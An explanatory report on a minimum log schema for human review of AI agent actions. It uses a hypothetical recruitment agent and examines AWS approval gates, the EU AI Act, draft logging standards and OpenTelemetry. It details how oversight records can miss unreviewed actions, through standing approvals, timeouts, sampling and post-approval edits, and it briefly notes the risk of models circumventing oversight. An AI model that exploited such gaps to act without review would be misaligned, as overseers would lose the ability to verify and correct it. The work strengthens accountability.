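# A minimum log schema for human oversight of AI agent actions

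## What a record of human review is for

A record of human review documents how a person reached a decision about an action that an AI system proposed. Companies that let AI systems act for them often promise that a person checks the important actions first. The record lets someone outside the company, such as a regulator or an auditor, test that promise months later, when the reviewer has forgotten the case. No adopted standard appears to prescribe what the record must contain, though several laws, draft standards and vendors' manuals come close to doing so.

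An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by choosing and taking a series of actions. The language model at the centre of most agents only produces text, so it acts by writing tool calls, which ordinary software then runs. A tool call is a request to run a named function in another system with particular values, which programmers call parameters. For example, the function might be "send email", with the recipient, subject line and text as its parameters.

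A company can use an approval gate, which is software that holds a tool call until a person or a rule has decided whether it may run. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business for firms that build agents, describes one version. The workflow pauses and issues a token, a code that stands for the paused step. An approval application shows the request to the reviewer. When the reviewer responds, the application returns the token with a signal for success or failure, and the workflow continues or takes another path.

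In this design, the reviewer does not normally use the workflow system directly. The approval application holds the credentials and responds on the reviewer's behalf, so the workflow's history can record an approval without identifying who gave it. AWS therefore tells firms to add logs from the approval application, which include the reviewer's identity and reasons.

A log is a file or database where software adds a timestamped entry whenever something happens. Engineers mostly keep logs to find faults, and a log kept for that purpose is a poor record of human judgement.

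### Applicant 4471

A hypothetical employer uses a recruitment agent to sort job applications. The agent goes through applicant 4471's file and proposes to reject the application and email the applicant the decision. An approval gate holds the proposed action (the exact tool call with its parameters) until a human reviewer decides on it. The reviewer's screen shows a score and a two-line summary of the applicant, but not the CV. After six seconds, the reviewer clicks "approve" and the email goes out.

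An ordinary application log would record only that the mail function sent a message to a certain address at a certain time and that the server accepted it. That entry would be accurate, but it would be the same if the reviewer had spent ten minutes on the CV, or if somebody had switched off the review gate that week and nobody had looked at anything.

A decision made in six seconds may still be sound. Perhaps the job requires a driving licence, the applicant has none, and the first line of the summary said so. Or perhaps the summary was wrong and the CV would have shown it. To begin to tell these cases apart, an outsider needs the context shown, which is the information on the reviewer's display at the moment of the decision, as distinct from everything the agent had.

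AWS lists giving reviewers too little context as a common mistake. It considers review a formality when the reviewer gets only the proposed action, without the agent's reasoning, its data sources or the possible consequences. AWS recommends storing the full decision context before the request goes out and making it available in the interface where the reviewer decides. That helps, but it doesn't show what the reviewer saw. The CV of applicant 4471 could be available there without the reviewer ever opening it.

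### Before, during and after the action

The employer in the example has chosen approval before the action. It could have chosen monitoring with the power to stop, where the agent sends rejections without waiting for approval, but a person watches and can halt it. It could also have chosen review afterwards, where someone checks last week's rejections for bad ones.

Requiring human approval for every action may not be the safest choice. AWS warns that it tires reviewers and leads to rubber-stamp approvals. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from AWS, sorts actions by risk instead. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically, medium-risk actions run while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. Before a person sees any proposals, an automatic filter removes those that break a policy.

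OpenAI has called for an "action ledger", a list that lets users check afterwards what an agent did for them, without the delay of approving each step. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include the proposal among the cases in the companion report to the Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

These arrangements leave very different evidence. A gate can produce one decision for every action. Monitoring may leave a trace only when someone intervenes, so a month without interventions could mean that an attentive supervisor had no reason to act or that nobody was watching. Review afterwards can be careful and well documented, but it happens after applicant 4471 has read the email. An outsider therefore learns little from a company's statement that "humans oversee the agent" unless the company also specifies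 which arrangement it means, and for which actions.

### The questions an outsider would ask

To check independently the employer's claim that "a person approved this rejection," someone would need answers to the following questions.

1. What exactly did the agent propose?
2. What did the reviewer see when deciding?
3. Who decided, or what did?
4. What was the decision?
5. How long did it take?
6. Did the system carry out the action that the reviewer approved, or a different one?
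7. Did any action go ahead without review?

No statute sets out this list. It comes from taking the claim apart and asking for evidence of each piece.

The third question is worded oddly because a log entry can be marked "approved" even if no person reviewed the action. AWS describes persistent trust grants, which let a reviewer approve a pattern once so that later matching actions pass without a new request. Suppose the reviewer of applicant 4471 had ticked a box to allow every rejection below a certain score. Next week's rejections would pass through the gate without anyone looking at them, each perhaps marked "approved". AWS accepts such grants for routine operations if they are narrow, revocable and auditable, and it advises firms never to issue unlimited ones. A timeout can also produce a decision when no reviewer answers in the permitted window. AWS recommends that the system then normally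 block the action, but a firm could configure it to let the action through. The record therefore needs a decision source: a person, a standing permission, a rule, another model or a timeout.

Review latency is the time between the request reaching the reviewer and the decision. Calculating it requires two timestamps, and AWS asks for both. A single latency is weak evidence of how carefully someone reviewed a request, since a reviewer who took an hour may have been at lunch. Four hundred approvals in a row at six seconds each would be stronger evidence of careless review, especially if the firm's own procedure told reviewers to read the CV.

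For the sixth question, the record has to keep the action's parameters, not just a label such as "rejection email". One AWS product hands the whole function call back to the firm's application, which can show it to a user, validate it, change its parameters or refuse it. This is useful when a reviewer wants to soften a harsh email, but the applicant then receives a different message from the one the agent proposed. An outsider needs both versions to see the change, and a recorded name to know who made it.

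The outsider can't answer the last question from the review records alone, because an action that bypassed the gate left no review record. The outsider needs to compare those records with a list from a system that the gate does not control, such as the mail server's list of sent messages. If the server sent more rejections than the gate released, some were sent without review.

AWS's recommended log covers much of this. It records the reviewer's identity, the times of notification and response, the operation under review, the decision and any escalation to another reviewer. To link the review to what the agent then did, AWS suggests pairing the approval application's log with the agent's own trace. All of this is advice to AWS's customers, and no one has to follow it.

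### Auditability, and the person missing from it

Auditability, as Bengio and colleagues define it, is the closest thing to a general principle. It means that an agent's decisions and actions "must remain reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties" both during and after the agent's work. They divide responsibility for this among several parties. Developers build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and traces of the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. Deployers, the firms that use the agent, adapt the logging to their circumstances and protect it against tampering. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordination layer must keep the audit trail coherent.

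Nearly everything on that list describes the agent. A log could meet that standard by recording applicant 4471's CV, the score and the reasoning behind it, the tool call and the text of the email, yet omit the reviewer, the two-line summary and the six seconds. Bengio and colleagues treat human oversight as a separate principle, which is reasonable in a report. In a log, however, the agent's action and the human review belong in the same entry, because the record has to show whether this person decided on this action.

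They also conclude that regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and comprehensive enough to reconstruct what a system did. The evidence they quote is weaker than that, consisting of a traceability principle from the OECD, two Chinese documents that call for operational logs, and the EU AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems allow automatic recording of events. None of the quoted passages mentions tamper-evidence, which comes mostly from the industry examples in the same chapter, such as an IBM framework that ties each agent action to a cryptographic chain of evidence. Tamper-evidence looks like good practice that the law may or may not adopt.

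Google's guidance on agent security treats logs as a target for attackers because they may contain sensitive parameters and user input. A full record of the rejection of applicant 4471 would contain personal data about both the applicant and the reviewer.

### Who could ask

Three kinds of external body, meaning bodies outside the firm that runs the agent, come closest to being able to put these questions.

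In the European Union, market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act. They accept complaints from any person or company with grounds to suspect an infringement, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, so a rejected applicant could prompt an inquiry. Once the duties for high-risk systems take effect, Article 21 of the Act will require the provider of such a system, the party that develops or markets it, to give an authority access to the automatically generated logs on a reasoned request, but only if the logs are under the provider's control. In the example, the provider would be the software company that sold the recruitment agent, while the approval screen might well belong to the employer. A request to the provider could then return every step the agent took but nothing about the review, and the authority would have to ask the employer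 for that record.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires AI developers to undergo an annual independent audit by a private auditor, starting in 2028. This requirement goes further than the comparable laws of California and New York, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, may have no financial interest in the developer, and must describe the methodology and the nature of the information reviewed. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises, and may restrict copying and even note-taking. Any check of review records might therefore have to run on the developer's own machines.

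The Illinois audit would not apply to the recruitment agent's employer, because it covers only large frontier developers, which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These companies must publish how they manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight mechanisms. An auditor would therefore have good reason to ask whether any agent inside the company acted without review. But the audit provisions do not mention review records, so an auditor who requested them would have to rely on the general right of access.

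The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator that oversees brokers and broker-dealers in the United States, does not need a new law to ask firms how they supervise AI agents. Its Rule 3110 already requires each member firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system, whatever technology the firm uses. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists risks of agents, including agents that act "without human validation and approval" and multi-step reasoning that makes outcomes difficult to trace. According to the report, firms may wish to consider where to have a "human in the loop" and "how to track agent actions and decisions".

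FINRA says no more than that about agents, and it names no fields or retention period for an approval record. For generative AI in general, it suggests that monitoring may include storing logs of prompts and outputs and recording which model version the firm used and when. It also states that the report creates no new legal or regulatory requirements, so an examiner would have to cite the supervision rule itself, not the report, against a firm with poor records. Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, likewise said at a conference in New York that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. He added that FINRA wants to see people in the firms who are accountable for the results, and that this will matter more with agents.

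FINRA may still be forming its expectations. After the report came out, FINRA invited member firms to share how they are approaching agents, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*.

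## The EU AI Act and its draft logging standards

The European Union has gone further than FINRA by making logging for AI a legal duty, in Article 12 of the AI Act. The duty applies to high-risk systems, which face the Act's strictest rules. Annex III lists sensitive uses that count as high-risk, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. AI can also be high-risk when it works as a safety component of products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, which are covered by EU laws listed in Annex I.

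The agent that proposed to reject applicant 4471 falls under Annex III because it filters job applications and scores candidates. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but never those that profile people. Scoring people from their CVs looks like profiling, so an employer probably could not claim the exemption by arguing that the agent only prepares a decision for the reviewer.

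### When the duties begin

Article 12 does not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, they will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. The original deadlines were August 2026 and August 2027. The amendment mostly changed deadlines, and National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged.

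Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, quotes recital 40 of the amending regulation, which gives the "delayed availability of standards" and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the new dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the amendment does not tie these dates to the publication of standards, so the logging duty will begin in December 2027 even if the standards are unfinished. At least one company has already built a logging system to try to comply.

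Many existing systems will be exempt from these rules. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could therefore still run an old recruitment agent in 2029 with no duty under Article 12. Firms that sell agents often replace the underlying language model, so whether an agent stays exempt may depend on whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

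Mahale also notes that the new calendar leaves a gap. Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI, has applied since 2 August 2026. Applicant 4471 could already ask what part the agent played in the rejection, but nothing yet requires the logs needed to check the employer's answer. The employer might object that nobody can use Article 86 yet, because the same amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

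### Article 12, paragraph by paragraph

The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, has three paragraphs. Under paragraph 1, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. This requirement applies to how the provider builds the system. If the recruitment agent could record events but the employer had switched logging off, the agent would still meet paragraph 1 taken alone.

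"Automatic" means that software writes the entry. The entry can still be about a person's action, such as a reviewer's click recorded by an approval gate. The Act does not define "event".

Paragraph 2 supplies the purpose, which is a level of "traceability of the functioning" of the system that suits what the system is for. The logs must be able to capture events relevant for:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
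- post-market monitoring under Article 72, which is the provider's continuing collection of data on how the system performs in customers' hands;
- the deployer's own monitoring of the system under Article 26(5).

Paragraph 2 contains no field names or format. Each provider has to work out which events are relevant, and two competent providers could arrive at different lists.

Paragraph 3 has the only list of log contents, and it applies only to remote biometric identification systems. These systems identify people at a distance, typically without their active involvement, by comparing faces or other bodily features with a database, as when police compare camera footage with a watchlist. Their logs must be able to record, at a minimum, the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

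That last item refers to Article 14(5), which bars the deployer from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift the two-person rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

Paragraph 3 is the only part of Article 12 that requires the log to identify human reviewers. The log must name the people who verified a result, but it need not record their verdicts, how long each of them took or what each had on the screen. Two officers could confirm a match after glancing at the same thumbnail, and a log with both names would satisfy paragraph 3. The required start and end times don't show how long the review took, because they mark the period when the system was in use.

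### What Articles 14, 19, 21 and 26 add

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises what overseers should be able to do: understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its outputs correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust those outputs too much. They should also be able to disregard or override an output, or halt the system in a safe state.

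All of these are abilities, so the employer could meet much of Article 14 by showing an inspector a working "refuse" button, a training course on automation bias and a clear display of the score, without any evidence that a reviewer had ever pressed the button.

Article 26 covers the deployer, in this case the employer, which must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering and information technology, lists further tasks, including implementing the oversight measures and suspending use if risks or malfunctions arise. Article 26 does not require the employer to record what the assigned people decide. A training certificate and an organisation chart would be strong evidence that it assigned the right people.

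Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. If applicant 4471 complains seven months after the email, an employer that kept logs only for the minimum period may no longer have them.

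Article 21 lets authorities obtain the logs described in Article 12 from the provider, and Article 19 requires the provider to keep those same logs. An authority can also request any other information it needs to establish that the system conforms to the Act, and Article 26(12) obliges the deployer to cooperate. The authority may well ask for approval records, but it cannot obtain records that the employer never made, or deleted after a week because no law required it to keep them. Access to approval records therefore depends largely on whether approvals count as events under Article 12.

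### Whether Article 12 covers approvals

On a broad reading, Article 12 requires the recruitment agent to be able to log every approval and refusal. Some researchers go further and read it as requiring traces of the whole interaction between person and system. The best textual support for the broad reading is Article 72, on post-market monitoring, which requires the provider to collect data to evaluate whether the system still complies with the requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include effective human oversight under Article 14, and it's hard to see how a provider could evaluate that oversight without knowing what the overseers decided.

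The other purposes in paragraph 2 support the broad reading less directly. A run of refusals might mean the agent had begun to propose unfair rejections, which is a risk to fundamental rights. A long run of hasty approvals might mean the safeguard against unfair rejections had stopped working. The employer would need to know about either problem to monitor the agent properly.

On a narrow reading, Article 12 covers what the system does but not what people decide about it. Paragraph 2 concerns the system's "functioning", which does not obviously include a reviewer's judgement. Supporters of this reading can also argue that the legislature left out other reviewers deliberately, since it named human verifiers for biometric systems in paragraph 3.

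The argument from contrast would also allow a recruitment log to leave out all input data, because paragraph 3 lists the input data that led to a match. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion. Paragraph 3 sets a minimum for one class of system, which does not limit what paragraph 2 requires of the others.

The word "functioning" supports a better argument, but its strength depends on what counts as part of the system. If the software company sold the agent with a built-in approval gate to satisfy Article 14, the system itself holds, releases and blocks tool calls, so an approval is an event in its functioning. If the employer bought an agent without a gate and wrote its own approval screen, that screen may lie outside the provider's system.

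Under the broad reading, the log for applicant 4471 would show the proposed rejection, the request to the reviewer and the approval six seconds later. Under the narrow reading, it would show the CV as input, the score as output and the call that sent the email, with no record of the approval gate.

Article 12 does not expressly require a log of approvals, but a provider whose product includes the gate would struggle to explain why the gate's decisions are irrelevant to all three purposes. This is an inference from the wording, and a regulator or court could reject it. Even under this broad reading, the provider would have to log only the decision and presumably its time, not the two-line summary on the reviewer's screen. Outside biometrics, Article 12 does not expressly require the reviewer's name either.

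The meaning of "traceability" is also unsettled for the agent's own steps. Mahale simulated a chain of four steps in which two had no effect, one retrieved information, and the last acted on that information through a tool call. One method, designed to find the step at which the outcome became inevitable, identified the tool call in all 60 trials. Another, which measured how much each step's own choice changed the outcome, identified the retrieval in 52 of the 60. Mahale considers both answers defensible because they answer different questions, and adds that no record the Act currently requires would show which question a provider had in mind. The chain is a simplified example, and Mahale makes no claim about deployed systems. Still, even with a complete log of the recruitment agent's steps, people might disagree about whether the score or the summary led to the rejection, before they had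 considered the reviewer's role.

### How a standard would gain legal effect

Technical standards could supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. A standard gains legal effect in the EU when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows a cited standard, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. Providers don't have to use the standard, but those that don't must show that their own approach meets the requirements.

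One AI Act standard, EN 18286, has been cited. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning the internal procedures through which a provider keeps its systems compliant. Its presumption of conformity applies to Article 17, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains, so it gives providers no such presumption for logging or human oversight.

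Three other documents deal directly with those subjects. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging. The other two, prEN 18229-1 on logging and prEN 18229-3 on human oversight, are drafts (marked by "prEN") from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes the international text as providing the technical specification and the European text as tying it to the Act. This link is strong because prEN 18229-1 lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, which makes some or all of that standard's content a requirement of the European standard.

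National standards bodies voted on a draft of ISO/IEC 24970 until February 2026, and Smith reports that it had reached the final-draft stage by 5 June. It is unclear whether ISO has published it since then. The project page at DIN, the German standards body, uses the designation "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", but an undated catalogue entry at StandICT.eu labels it a final draft.

Both European drafts were last recorded at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework – Part 1: Logging* entered its enquiry on 28 May 2026, more than fifteen months after the due date, and its catalogue entry lists a forecast publication date of 30 May 2027. Providers would then have about six months before Article 12 applies to Annex III systems, and the Commission would still need to cite the standard. The entry for DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework – Part 3: Human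 oversight* (2026) lists 7 October 2026 as the end of the German enquiry on the oversight draft.

Standards bodies sell these drafts, and their free previews end before the clauses that matter most for a record of human review.

| Draft | Latest confirmed stage, December 2026 | Text in the free preview | Relevant clauses visible only as headings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 24970, AI system logging | Final draft; publication unconfirmed | 2025 draft, as far as part of 6.2 | 7.4 triggers from human oversight; 8.1 required information; 8.2 recommended information; Annex A information model |
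| prEN 18229-1, logging | Enquiry | As far as the start of 5.2.2 | 5.5 events to log; 5.6.5 natural persons involved in review |
| prEN 18229-3, human oversight | Enquiry | Contents page only | All clauses |

The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a 27 November request that the Commission make the development of these standards more transparent.

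### ISO/IEC 24970 and the human controller

ISO/IEC's draft *Artificial intelligence – AI system logging* (2025) comes close to describing an approval record in several places. It lists decisions reached through human-in-the-loop mechanisms, such as approving a transaction, among the things a log can include. It also lists a "user override event" as one type of event and screenshots as a free-form kind of log entry. A screenshot from the moment of decision would be good evidence of the context shown to the reviewer.

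The draft does not require logs to include decisions, overrides or screenshots. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. The draft presents logging decisions as a possibility and mentions overrides and screenshots only as examples.

Clause 6.1 requires systems to log events that "controllers" cause or observe, although the provider selects the relevant events according to risk. The draft defines a controller as an authorised human "or another external agent" that performs a control, which means comparing the system's output with the expected output and taking corrective action when they don't match.

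Both definitions create problems for recording human review. A controller may be another piece of software, so a log entry that attributes a decision to "the controller" does not establish that a person made it. A reviewer who approves the rejection of applicant 4471 has corrected nothing. Checking an output and finding it acceptable is arguably still a control, but the definition could be read as allowing a provider to log refusals but not approvals.

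Clause 7.4, on triggers from human oversight, should resolve this. It must be short, because clause 8 starts on the same page. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises the draft, describes these triggers as interventions by users or operators. If that is accurate, the clause would cover a reviewer overruling a rejection but might not cover one approving four hundred rejections in a row.

VDE's list of information to log is mostly useful for finding faults. It contains error codes, retry attempts, recovery steps, time stamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. A user ID could identify a reviewer, but the list has no entry for the reviewer's decision, the reason for it or what the reviewer was shown. VDE's summary may be incomplete, since it is brief and predates the final draft. It also doesn't separate required from recommended information, although the standard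 does, and VDE sells consulting on the subject.

The example information model in Annex A may be more detailed, but the annex is informative, so nobody has to follow it. VDE notes that the standard imposes no fixed schema. Two employers could therefore both comply and still produce logs that an auditor could not compare without a lot of translation.

The draft requires traceability between log entries, such as the approval and the email that followed it, only where it is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. It recommends time stamps but does not require them, though any time stamp must be accurate enough for its use.

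The documentation rules may help an outsider more than the log rules do. A provider must, as applicable, explain and justify its criteria for deciding which events are relevant and which to log, and it must specify any interaction with human controllers. An auditor who found no approvals in the recruitment agent's log could check the documentation to see whether the provider had left them out on purpose, and why.

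### prEN 18229-1 and the meaning of traceability

The European logging draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, and a note adds that this includes an expected change that does not occur. The note could help find actions that bypassed the gate. If every rejection should have an approval, a system could log a rejection without one as an event. The draft's own examples of events, however, all concern machines and data, such as sensor readings, processor load, prediction accuracy and security status.

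Its definition of traceability at first supports the narrow reading of Article 12. A note on that article defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The note does not mention reviewers.

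But a system's intended purpose includes the conditions of use that the provider sets in its instructions. Suppose the instructions allow the recruitment agent to send rejections only after a person has approved them. An authority would then need some evidence of the approvals to verify that the agent had stayed within its intended purpose. A provider may therefore have to log human approval if its instructions require it, and would have less to prove if they never mentioned it. That would give providers a perverse incentive to leave approval out of their instructions, unless Article 14 is enough to stop them.

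The draft may also lengthen retention. The provider must consider whether any harm from a hazardous situation would be irreversible. If so, it must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, even when the person affected doesn't know about it. An applicant the agent rejected because of a discriminatory score may not learn of the discrimination for years, if ever. If losing the job counts as irreversible, keeping logs for six months would not be enough.

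Clause 5.6.5, "Natural persons involved in review", is the only clause in the draft whose heading mentions human reviewers. It belongs to the section on remote biometric identification and evidently covers the names that Article 12(3) requires. It is unclear from the heading whether the clause also covers verdicts and times. Clause 5.5.6, on events that help deployers monitor operation, applies more widely and might include approvals. An employer could also apply the biometric clause to recruitment, but the Act does not require this.

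### prEN 18229-3 and oversight without a log

In December 2025, AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), from Spain's AI supervision agency, still described a single draft standard, prEN 18229-1, as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. CEN and CENELEC have since split logging and human oversight into separate drafts. A record of human review belongs to both subjects, and both drafts could now omit it.

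DIN says the oversight draft, like the logging draft, is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. One part of the oversight draft covers measures that deployers carry out themselves, but an employer that writes its own approval screen is not the main audience.

DIN's contents page lists three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Approval before each action, which the recruitment agent's employer chose, has no heading of its own and might come under one of these categories or none. Other headings cover the functions to disregard, override or reverse an output. There are also headings for tests for automation bias and for overload of the people in charge, both of which would matter to an auditor trying to explain four hundred quick approvals.

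The biometric part again has the closest thing to an approval gate, a clause headed "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs". The clauses after it cover the review process and its interface, the reviewers' independence and competence, and documentation. Together, these headings cover much of what an outsider would want to know about a review, but only for one kind of system.

For non-biometric systems, the clause on retrospective review may well require some record, since a reviewer needs something to look back on. Outside the biometric part, the headings that mention documentation concern the oversight measures, the instructions for use and the technical documentation, all of which firms can write before a given applicant sends in a CV.

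## OpenTelemetry and the logs agents already produce

Companies are already running agents that produce logs while the standards bodies finish their drafts. Many of these agents use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that gives software a common format for reporting on its own operation, so that an engineer can follow one task through products from several makers. These reports mostly leave out human approvals, although some coding agents come closer to including them than the common format does. If the reports did include them, an outside body might get most of what it needs without waiting for a standard.

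### The rejection email as a span

The basic unit in OpenTelemetry is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and named values called attributes. A trace is the set of spans that belong to one task. Each span except the first points to its parent, the operation that started it, so an engineer can see that a slow answer came from a slow database query three levels below it. Software can also emit events, which mark a single moment.

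The format alone doesn't make logs comparable, because one firm could name an attribute "tool" and another "function_called". OpenTelemetry therefore publishes semantic conventions, which are lists of agreed names and meanings. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a span called `invoke_agent` for a run of an agent. The span has attributes for the agent's identifier, name and version, and for the conversation the run belongs to. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines another span, `execute_tool`, for each tool the agent runs.

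Suppose the recruitment agent requested the email to applicant 4471 at 10:15:00, the reviewer approved it at 10:15:06, and the mail server accepted it a second later. The employer's software might then produce this span:

| Part of the span | Value | Requirement level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | `execute_tool send_email` | Recommended |
| Start and end | 10:15:06 to 10:15:07 | Part of every span |
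| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `execute_tool` | Required |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `send_email` | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.type` | `function` | Recommended if available |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | `call_83f2` | Recommended if available |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | The recipient, subject line and text | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | "Accepted" | Opt-in |

"Opt-in" means the software leaves the attribute out unless someone turns it on. With the default settings, the last two rows would be missing, and the span would show only that the agent ran `send_email` for one second without an error. The ordinary mail log at least had the recipient's address. To find applicant 4471 in the trace, an outsider would need another record linking the applicant to the call or the conversation.

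The span would look the same if the employer had switched the approval gate off. If the reviewer had refused the email, there would probably be no `execute_tool` span, because no tool would have run.

### No attribute for an approval

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists 50 current attributes for generative AI. Most describe the call to the language model, such as the model's name, its settings and the amount of text it processed. None records a reviewer, a decision or the permission under which a tool ran. The list also names nine kinds of operation, including invoking an agent and running a tool, but none for asking a person.

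The closest match is a group of four attributes for evaluations, which hold the name of a test, a score, a label such as "pass" and an explanation. An engineer could record an evaluation called "human review" with the label "pass" and the reviewer's reasons as the explanation. But the attributes are meant for evaluating the quality of a model's response, and none of them identifies the evaluator, so a "pass" from a person would look much like one from an automated test.

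In a critique of the conventions, TinyFish also finds no attribute for a human approval and nothing that ties an approval to the specific action it authorised. It attributes both gaps to the conventions being written for developers looking for bugs. A developer wants to know which version of the agent ran, while an auditor wants to know who authorised the agent to act and within what limits.

A firm that added its own approval record could link the approval to a tool call by copying the call's identifier into the record. However, the identifier would stay the same if software changed the text of the email between approval and sending. To bind the approval to the email's content, the record would also need the approved parameters or a hash of them (a short fingerprint that changes if the data change).

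In *Proposal*, a GitHub request to OpenTelemetry, slovingu8688-beep describes an event that would fill part of the gap. The event would attach to existing spans and show that software evaluated an action and deliberately did not carry it out, which the `execute_tool` span doesn't record. The proposal cites traceability under Article 12 of the AI Act as a reason for adding the event. But it refers to "judgment" in general and doesn't mention reviewers, so a refusal by a rule and a refusal by a person could produce the same event. In January 2026 the proposal was still awaiting triage and was labelled as needing experts.

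### Names that may still change

OpenTelemetry moved its conventions for generative AI into a separate repository in June 2026, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). Their status there is "Development", and the repository had no official release as of 21 August. The list of 50 attributes shows the conventions as they were at the time of the move. Wang's overview of the new repository includes operations that the old list lacks, such as planning and the use of memory, but none for approval. The maintainers may have added one since.

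Greptime (2026), a database vendor, considers the core concepts settled but warns that names and structures may change. Some already have. The attribute for text that a model's provider stores in a cache used to end in `cache_creation.input_tokens`, and in newer versions it ends in `cache_write.input_tokens`. Oversight doesn't depend on that attribute, but renaming the attributes that record a tool's name or arguments would matter. An auditor's query for the old name would return nothing from the newer logs, and the auditor could easily mistake that for an absence of events.

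OpenTelemetry also advises software that already uses version 1.36 or earlier of its conventions to keep emitting the old names by default. Two agents at the same employer could therefore log the same fact under different names for years. An outsider would need to know which version each agent used and when it switched.

### Why a debugging trace is weak evidence

Engineers rarely need every trace, so many firms keep only a sample, such as one in ten. A sample is usually enough to find out why emails are slow, but not enough to compare approvals with the mail server's list.

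Suppose the mail server sent 1,000 rejection emails, three of them without approval. With complete records, the outsider would count 997 approvals and could find the three unapproved emails. If the firm kept each approval record with a probability of one in ten, the outsider would expect about 100 records whether or not anyone had bypassed the gate. That number would typically vary by about ten either way by chance, so three missing approvals wouldn't be noticeable. Looking up individual emails wouldn't help either, because about 900 would have no record.

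A firm can avoid losing approval records to sampling by keeping every trace that involves an approval gate. It can also export approvals separately as log events and keep all of those, because OpenTelemetry's sampling applies to traces. Both are easy, but an engineer trying to cut storage costs has no particular reason to do either.

Another problem is that, under OpenTelemetry's conventions, software should not record instructions, inputs and outputs by default, because they are large and often sensitive and because firms may want to restrict access to them more than to operational data. Users can opt in to recording this content on the spans, an approach OpenTelemetry considers best suited to settings such as test environments. For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, it recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference on the span.

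This last arrangement could suit a record of human review. The employer could keep the CV and the email in a store with strict access rules and put only pointers to them in the trace. However, the conventions don't yet define how to write these pointers, and the section on them is still marked "TODO". The conventions also recommend that software pass content to the store even when the sampler drops the span, so the employer might keep the CV but lose the pointer to it.

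With full content capture, the trace would contain the model's input and output, including applicant 4471's whole CV, but it still would not contain the context shown to the reviewer.

The conventions don't specify whether an `execute_tool` span starts when the agent requests the tool or when the gate releases it. In the example, the span could last one second if it covers only the tool's execution, or seven if it also includes the six-second wait for human approval. A reader who saw only the seven-second total could not tell whether most of that time was spent waiting for approval or for a slow mail server.

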